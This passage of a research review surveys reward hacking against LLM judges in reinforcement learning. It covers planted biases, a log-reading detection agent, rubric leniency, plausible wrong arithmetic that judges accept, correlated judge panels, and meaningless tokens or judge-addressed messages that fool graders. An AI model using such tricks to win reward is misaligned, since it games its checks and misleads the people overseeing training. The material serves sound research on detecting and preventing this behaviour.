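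The policy could produce polite closings almost every time on request, and the same kind of bias took hold fastest on HealthBench, so lack of ability can't explain why tone failed to spread on VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues suggest that such closings are rare in answers to instruction-following tasks, and that rigid layouts are rare in answers to medical questions. If none of the answers in a GRPO group has the feature, the bonus gives no answer an advantage. Samples from the starting policy might therefore help predict which exploits it will find. Wang and colleagues also expect that much longer training could have led the policy to both features, so the two runs show resistance only within the usual training time.

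### Finding the onset from the training logs

Developers normally have only the logs. To test whether these are enough to detect a bias, Wang and colleagues built a detection agent, a language model that can open the logs, run its own analyses and track its hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores at each step, but not to the clean scores or bonuses. In successful runs, it compares early and late answers, identifies a suspicious habit, counts how often the habit occurs at steps in between, and then looks more closely at the steps around which the habit becomes more common.

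With Qwen3.5-plus, the detection agent came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five of the six hacked runs. In the sixth, which had the format bias on VerInstruct, it put the onset at step 383 instead of 301, within the range of 301 to 443. Its errors totaled 120 steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same model and 269 to 420 steps with three Claude models. The detection agent cost about 5 cents per run, compared with about $1.50 for Claude Code with the two larger Claude models.

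Simpler monitors, which judged each step separately, did worse. They read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. They flagged none of the three HealthBench runs, even with access to the overall score. A polite closing looks harmless in a single answer, and only comparing answers over time shows that it has become routine.

The agent was better at identifying when a change began than at explaining it. A version using another model, Qwen3.5-397B, placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but labelled the exploit a format template. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. Each run also had only one planted bias, which left visible traces in the text. Wang and colleagues expect that subtler exploits may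 need stronger external evaluation or human help.

### How a planted bonus differs from a real bias

CHERRL's bonus is simpler than a real bias. It is a fixed amount that is either added or not, and it never depends on the question. At 0.5, it is worth half the range of the rubric score. A real judge may favour a feature only slightly, favour it in some contexts and penalise it in others, or stop favouring it when an answer overuses it. Several real biases can also conflict. The experiment therefore shows that a policy will exploit a consistent preference if it finds one, but not how often real judges have one. All the runs also used the same small policy.

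Experiments without planted biases can help fill this gap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

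| Training judge | Medicine: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the rate under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation than the rate's level, because random mistakes also produce new credits that a panel would reject. A steady rate near 20% need not mean that the policy is exploiting the judge. The paper, however, describes the stronger judge's rate as a sign of reduced but continuing exploitation.

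The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, which gave the same ranking. Under training with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though the score from the training judge was still rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end.

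The policy mainly exploited the judge's leniency, rather than bonuses for a particular word or a boast like those in CHERRL. In 36% of the exploited errors, the judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29%, it accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

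The same researchers also found a warning signal that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write ten answers per prompt with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This difference in log-probability shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four runs, the measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's. With the weak judge, it stopped improving in mid-training, so a developer could have used it to decide when to stop. Unlike Wang and colleagues' agent, it doesn't identify what the policy is exploiting.

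### When the rubric is at fault

An accurate judge can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out what is wrong with them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that in Scale AI's experiment with a stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Completeness scores rose by 1.07 points, while scores for conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

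Criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Some of these concern safety, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a policy can satisfy them by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer. Replacing the judge would not help, because the judge correctly marks the disclaimer as present. The judges that rated overall quality without a rubric are also language models, so they may be biased too, although a bias towards longer answers would have favoured the trained policy.

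*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports another unplanted case. Its medical and science policies learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers, as measured by a stronger judge on benchmarks outside the training domain. The paper's remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy cannot rely on the same criteria throughout. The judge grades all answers to a prompt on the same reduced rubric, which keeps their rewards comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and kept the score on the training domain close to the baseline. Removing criteria should help most when the exploit depends on particular ones. If a boast makes the judge more lenient on every criterion, it will still reward the boast under the remaining criteria.

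Not every rubric-based run produces longer answers. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy for 50 steps on instruction-following prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. The average validation answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The same validation prompts were used to choose the checkpoint, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. The run was also short. All six of Wang and colleagues' onsets came after step 50, although steps in different experiments are not directly comparable.

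### What developers report from their own models

Developers of large models have described similar problems, usually with fewer measurements. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the company Moonshot AI, describes a policy that judges its own answers. For open-ended prompts, K2 compares these answers in pairs using several sets of rubrics, including "prescriptive" ones that aim to eliminate reward hacking. For instruction following, the developers added a separate check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Such claims are similar to the self-praise in CHERRL. But the report describes them as a potential behaviour, so the check is evidence that the developers were concerned about them, not of how often they occurred.

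K2's developers also took two broader precautions. They kept retraining the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, so that its standards would keep up with the changing policy. They also set a maximum length for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it, because reinforcement learning often makes answers much longer, and the extra length brings too little benefit outside reasoning tasks.

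In the best-documented case from a widely used product, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit and reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

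OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from an AI judge or a rubric, so the case shows only that a reward can favour particular words, as CHERRL's lexical bonus does, without anyone planting that preference. It also isn't clearly reward hacking, since OpenAI gives no measure of whether the answers became worse, and occasionally mentioning a goblin may suit a playful personality.

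The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the instructions asked for that personality, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. OpenAI suggests that later training reinforced the habit, because some of the models' answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and many such examples for GPT-5.5 contained the words. In CHERRL the bonus applied to every prompt, so its runs could not show this kind of spread.

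OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to instruct the model to avoid them in its coding tool, Codex.

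## Wrong answers in arithmetic that judges accept

A wrong answer that looks right is harder to find than creature words or bold headings, which a program can count once someone has noticed them. It may resemble a correct answer in every other respect. The distractor feature here is plausibility, meaning fluent steps, the expected layout and a confident final number. School arithmetic is useful for studying this feature because each problem has one correct result, and a program can check the policy's final number against it.

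### A model that marks its own work

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used the same model as policy and judge. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems. The model then judged each answer reference-free, meaning that it saw the problem but not the correct answer. DPO trained the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same problem. A separate program compared the policy's final numbers with the known solutions, but its results played no part in training.

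Before training, the judge accepted 72% of the policy's answers to 1,319 test problems. After two rounds it accepted 94%, averaged over three runs. True accuracy hardly changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had tidy steps but faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the rise in acceptance.

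Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the policy's usual reasoning and requiring it to return only its working and final answer in a fixed format. With normal reasoning, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only about 0.09 after training. There was no such gap on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that the policy answered correctly 89% of the time.

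### The gap and its ceiling

A short calculation explains why accuracy matters so much. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate is then

acceptance = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's success:

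gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the judge's false-positive rate was 0.651 and its false-negative rate was 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. After training, in the run for which Zhou gives the full error rates, accuracy was 0.202, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the false-negative rate was 0.035. The gap in that run was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716, slightly below the three-run average of 0.735. More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of the untrained policy's wrong answers.

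The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, and the other term only makes the gap smaller, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy. A judge that accepts everything reaches this limit, overstating the policy's success by the share of wrong answers. The limit follows from the definitions, but an experiment could refute the claim that training leaves accuracy unchanged, which would let a developer calculate the limit in advance.

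| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, normal reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

With normal reasoning, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap was small because there were few wrong answers. This result comes from a single run. On TruthfulQA, the gap was negative because the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

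The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the policy usually fails, whether its reasoning is on or off. Zhou had the smaller Qwen3-1.7B write programs with its normal reasoning and then judge them, and used unit tests to check which programs worked. With one attempt per problem, the gap was 0.20. When the judge picked its top choice from 16 attempts, the gap grew to 0.59, but the share of working programs rose only from 27% to 29%.

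Chance also affects whether the acceptance rate rises. Zhou repeated the arithmetic experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as policy and judge, changing only the random seed. The rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

### Random mistakes and learnable ones

Flat accuracy alone doesn't show that the judge held the policy back, because accuracy rose by only 3 points even when Zhou rewarded correct final numbers instead of the judge's verdicts. Two short rounds of DPO could improve accuracy only a little in either case. The judge's acceptance rate is better evidence of its effect. It rose by 14 points when the judge's own verdicts supplied the labels, but showed no inflation with the true labels.

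Imperfect verdicts can still teach a policy. If a judge's mistakes depend on nothing about an answer except whether it is correct, its average verdict is

false-positive rate + (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate) × truth

where truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the first term, so the mistakes only shrink the signal to the fraction in brackets. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the policy still rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards.

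Errors that a policy can learn to trigger do more harm, even if they are rare at first. For Zhou's judge, the fraction in brackets fell from 0.31 before training to 0.06 afterwards, although the judge stayed the same. The policy had moved towards wrong answers that the judge couldn't tell from right ones. Gupta and Joshi also find that model judges tend to err on the side of accepting. On one mathematics test, a model judge accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones.

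### Other judges and larger ones

A policy might have learned only the quirks of its own judge, so Zhou showed the same answers to judges that had taken no part in the training. The figures below come from the run, out of three, in which the panel accepted the fewest wrong answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Correct answers accepted after training |
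|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 96.9% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma | 43.8% | 55.2% | 63.8% |

The same errors misled every judge in the table. Larger Qwen models accepted fewer of them, but a judge 3.5 times the size of the policy still accepted 77%. The Llama judge accepted the fewest, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct answers, so its verdicts were hardly more informative than the others'.

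Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give some reason to prefer a judge from another family. They tested 37 models as checkers of one another's solutions on nine benchmarks. Models tended to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own, and checking across families improved results more than self-checking did. They measured a checker's usefulness as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all answers. By that measure, Zhou's judge scored about 7 points before training, when 28% of accepted answers were correct, and 1 point afterwards. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy against the Llama judge, the gap was smaller but still large, reaching 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same 128 test problems.

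### Why a panel shares the flaw

The panel in the table accepts an answer only if all three judges accept it, the strictest possible rule. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs.

Zhou explains this by assuming that all reference-free judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of all wrong answers are plausible and each judge accepts 90% of those, while the other half are clumsy and each judge accepts 10%. Every judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their errors were independent, three judges would all accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Instead, they all accept 73% of the plausible answers and almost none of the clumsy ones, or 36.5% of wrong answers overall. If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate at which all three accept a wrong answer rises to 73%. Majority votes and weighted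 votes have the same weakness, because any rule that favors answers with more approval will accept one that convinces every judge.

All three judges accepted 55% of the wrong answers, mostly because each judge is lenient. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47%. The other 8 points come from correlation between the judges, which supports the idea that they respond to a shared signal.

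Training against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted on the 128 test problems from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Panels outside arithmetic have the same difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families to label the relations between short statements, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges holds about as much information as this number of independent ones:

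effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With nine judges and ρ = 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On one data set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Established methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors.

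More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three amounted to about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open models two prompts, amounted to about 3.5 independent votes on a larger set of pairs.

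Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's votes more independent but did not always make its verdict more accurate. A panel of six frontier and five small models had 3.8 effective votes, yet its majority was right on 91.5% of the 400 pairs, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues trained a policy against these panels, so the figures measure how much the judges' errors overlap before training pushes a policy toward those errors.

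### A judge that answers first

Zhou then told the judge to recompute the answer and reject it when in doubt, but this did little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and could accept only if the two matched. This lowered the false-positive rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The same requirement lowered a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

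Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If its own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging, the false-positive rate can't exceed the judge's error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, so the limit was 7%. The false-positive rate under the recompute instruction was 71.9%, far above that limit, and Zhou concludes that the visible answer influenced the judge's supposed recalculation.

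Some of the improvement may come from letting the judge reason rather than from the order of the steps. Zhou's ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to return only two scores and an explanation, which left little room to redo the arithmetic. For the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems itself had reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning off. A test that allowed equal room for reasoning under both instructions would separate the two causes.

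Such verdicts also worked as a training signal. Zhou repeated the DPO experiment with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds and three runs. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the change prevented the deception without teaching the policy any arithmetic.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task and an answer short enough to match exactly. In the programming experiment with 16 attempts, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own programs were mostly wrong. The judge's answers are least reliable on hard problems, where a developer most needs them. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the policy would also accept the policy's wrong answers. Essays and medical advice have no single result to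 match, and Zhou leaves extending the method to such answers for future work.

### Twelve pairings of judge and policy

In Zhou's main experiment, the judge was a copy of the policy and the policy could not reason normally. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) removed both conditions. Wang first trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to write out their working on GSM8K problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. Wang then trained them using GRPO, without a KL penalty, against separate judges of up to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings with two to four runs each. The judge was not given the correct answer and wrote no reasoning. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge made "Yes" than "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

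In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly finds 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then writes "5 (Randy) + 8 (Peter) + 28 (Quincy) = 31 pictures", when the total is 41. The strongest Qwen judge, with 7 billion parameters, accepted this answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. A judge that had added the three numbers itself would have had good reason to reject it, but Wang did not test judges that solve the problem before grading.

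Most of the errors were less simple. An AI agent classified 220 wrong or apparently wrong answers that judges had accepted. In 127 of them, the arithmetic was correct until the plan went wrong, for example by skipping a step. Another 54 contained a faulty calculation, and 28 misread a number or relation in the problem. Wang found no meaningless strings of the kind that have fooled other judges.

The table shows the smaller policy's results. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A judge that guessed at random would get 0.5.

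| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy at step 150 (33% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

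The policy lost most of its arithmetic ability when trained with the weakest judges, while its accuracy held steady with the strongest. Across all 12 pairings, the average gain in held-out accuracy never exceeded 0.04 during training.

To test whether the judges were responsible for the missing gain, Wang ran the same training with the true label as the reward. The larger policy gained 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096). The smaller policy gained 0.022 (−0.015 to 0.059), so even correct labels brought it no detectable improvement in 150 steps. The missing gain can therefore be attributed to the judges only for the larger policy. Even there the evidence is modest, because the policy's best average gain under a judge was 0.037 and small real gains remain possible.

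Accuracy looked better in the training logs, where it rose for sampled answers in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the smaller policy, it rose from about 22% to a peak of between 29% and 47%. Wang checked four of these rises with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and found that greedy accuracy hardly changed. The policy had mostly learned to give the answer it was already most likely to give more consistently, and the same thing happened early in training with true labels. A developer who watched only the sampled answers could have mistaken this for better arithmetic.

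### Judge strength or the gap between judge and policy

Wang mainly asked whether the problem depends on how good the judge is or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. The second view comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a policy of the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Unlike Zhou's and Wang's policies, this one improved at first. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. It also learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge. When Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to 50 words, accuracy began to fall sooner.

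That result doesn't show which of the two views is right, because weakening the judge both lowers its quality and widens its disadvantage. Other evidence suggests that the policy's ability matters. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that strong models make coherent, well-structured errors that judges tend to accept, while weak models contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to catch. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

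Wang separated the two factors by comparing selected pairings of judge and policy. A judge with 3 billion parameters has a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion policy than a judge with 7 billion has over the 1.5-billion policy, in both size and measured skill. If this advantage protected a judge, the 3-billion judge should have resisted wrong answers for at least as long as the 7-billion judge. Instead, it lost half of its initial resistance after about 26 steps, compared with 90 steps for the 7-billion judge. A second comparison showed the same pattern.

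Across the 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up accepting a smaller share of the wrong answers they could have caught at the start. The correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies. Wang concedes that 12 pairings can't formally separate the judge's quality from its advantage. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so this design didn't test the case that worries Kenton and colleagues.

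Kenton and colleagues' remedy is to help the weaker judge through debate training, in which the policy also plays a critic that argues against each solution and earns reward when the judge rejects it. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training with true labels, and did not fall afterward. Without a word limit, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for length.

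Zhou and Wang agree that a larger judge from the same family accepts fewer wrong answers from a given policy, but that this isn't enough. Wang's best judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers after training. They differ on what happens when the judge and policy both get larger. In Zhou's experiments with self-judging models, the gap was 0.64 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.61 at 4 billion, 0.62 at 8 billion and 0.53 at 14 billion, so a better judge protected little against an equally improved policy. These results fit the gap view better than Wang's comparisons do. Wang's policies were far smaller, and perhaps too weak to produce the coherent errors that make a strong policy hard to judge.

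The two studies also seem to differ on whether errors that fool one judge fool others. Zhou describes a blind spot common to all reference-free judges. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, and measured the share of its initial resistance that they overcame. The share was 5% or less for answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, and between 7% and 36% for answers that had fooled the two stronger ones. By the same measure, the wrong answers in Zhou's table overcame 17% of the Llama judge's resistance, which is within Wang's range, but 65% of the Gemma judge's. How far the blind spot extends may therefore depend more on which judges an experimenter compares than on how the policy learned to exploit it.

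## Meaningless strings that judges mark as correct

The judges in the arithmetic experiments had to assess answers without being given the correct ones. A reference-based judge has an easier task, because it is given the correct answer and only has to check whether the policy's answer matches. Developers use these judges where a program would reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. But the judges sometimes accept an answer that contains no result, such as a lone bracket or a phrase that announces a solution.

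### A policy that stopped answering

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run collapsed. They were training a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and replied only yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered with only the same two-word opening phrase 94% of the time. The judge marked about 90% of its answers correct. The run had a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.01 was too small to prevent the collapse.

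They then tested ten meaningless strings on many judges, using five sets of questions ranging from general knowledge to competition mathematics. The strings were punctuation marks, a blank space and opening phrases in several languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
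| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on ordinary verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, also fine-tuned on rejected openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These averages combine very different acceptance rates on different question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted under 1% of the strings on one general set and 28% on competition mathematics. o1 accepted 18% on school arithmetic and under 1% on competition mathematics.

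The larger Qwen judge did worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the problem themselves and then compare their own result, rather than the policy's answer, with the reference. The two would usually match, whatever the policy wrote. When they removed the question from the prompt, the rate at which the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted meaningless strings fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions. Solving each problem first protected Zhou's judge because it then had to compare its result with the policy's answer.

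Letting the judge reason and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable defence. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false-positive rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 13% to 40%.

The last two rows of the table show the remedy. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge still agreed closely with human verdicts on real answers. The version trained on the ordinary examples alone already had most of the improvement over the original 7-billion-parameter model, although it also used a different prompt. Zhao and colleagues report no training run that used the new judge to supply the reward.

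### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may poorly predict how well it works in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using GRPO and a two-stage check. A program first compared each answer with the reference answer, and a judge reviewed only the answers the program rejected. Programs of this kind almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of correct ones on average.

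With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the policy's average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the program alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge. Among answers that the program had rejected, the judge now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But after the policy had trained with this judge for about 450 steps, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long runs of random characters, which the judge marked as correct. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6, hardly better than with the program alone.

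The same happened on science questions, where the reward and GPT-4o's assessment diverged after about 200 steps. The policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 36.4% before training and 41.4% after training with the program alone.

One of the judge's written explanations suggests how it could accept a lone bracket. The reference answer was 0.3, and the judge used it to fill in the result missing from the policy's answer. It described that answer as {0.3}, a set containing the number, and concluded that the two were equivalent.

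Fine-tuning may not be the only reason the second judge was weaker. Huang and colleagues included the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt but not in the original judge's, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that including it can make a judge easier to fool. The prompt may also help explain why the two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B. In Huang and colleagues' tests of 13 kinds of pattern, the model accepted only 1.2% of the meaningless answers. Their usual prompt for judges they had not trained omitted the question and told the judge to reject nonsense.

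xVerify, a different kind of judge, did hold up in training. Its developers trained it to give a verdict without writing any reasoning, and it accepted almost none of the test patterns. When Huang and colleagues used its 3-billion-parameter version in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment at every checkpoint they report, up to step 550. Skipping the reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' judges also answered only yes or no. A judge that accepts few wrong answers may also reject many correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39% of correct ones.

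The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted lone symbols on 24% of the test problems, yet the policy never exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to find it, but the result remains unexplained.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to obtain the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded answers it should collect per training step at the start:

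exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. One pattern makes up 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 accepted answers per step. A second pattern makes up 0.5% of answers, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2. The policy should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

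Exposure also roughly predicts when the first pattern will take hold. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, this happened at about step 281 / exposure^1.03. By that formula, the first pattern in the example would take hold near step 90, and the second would take hold near step 240 if it had no competition.

Unlike the odds ratio that Wang and colleagues used for planted biases, exposure reflects how common a pattern is.

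### Fourteen patterns at three doses

To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues controlled how often the policy produced each pattern. They chose 14 kinds of pattern, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. These included symbols, opening phrases, random text, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and messages disguised as instructions to the judge.

The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the solutions. They made three such policies, so that each pattern had each percentage once. They sampled each policy to measure how often it produced the patterns, and tested each judge on 471 problems to measure how often it accepted them. They recorded every exposure before training began.

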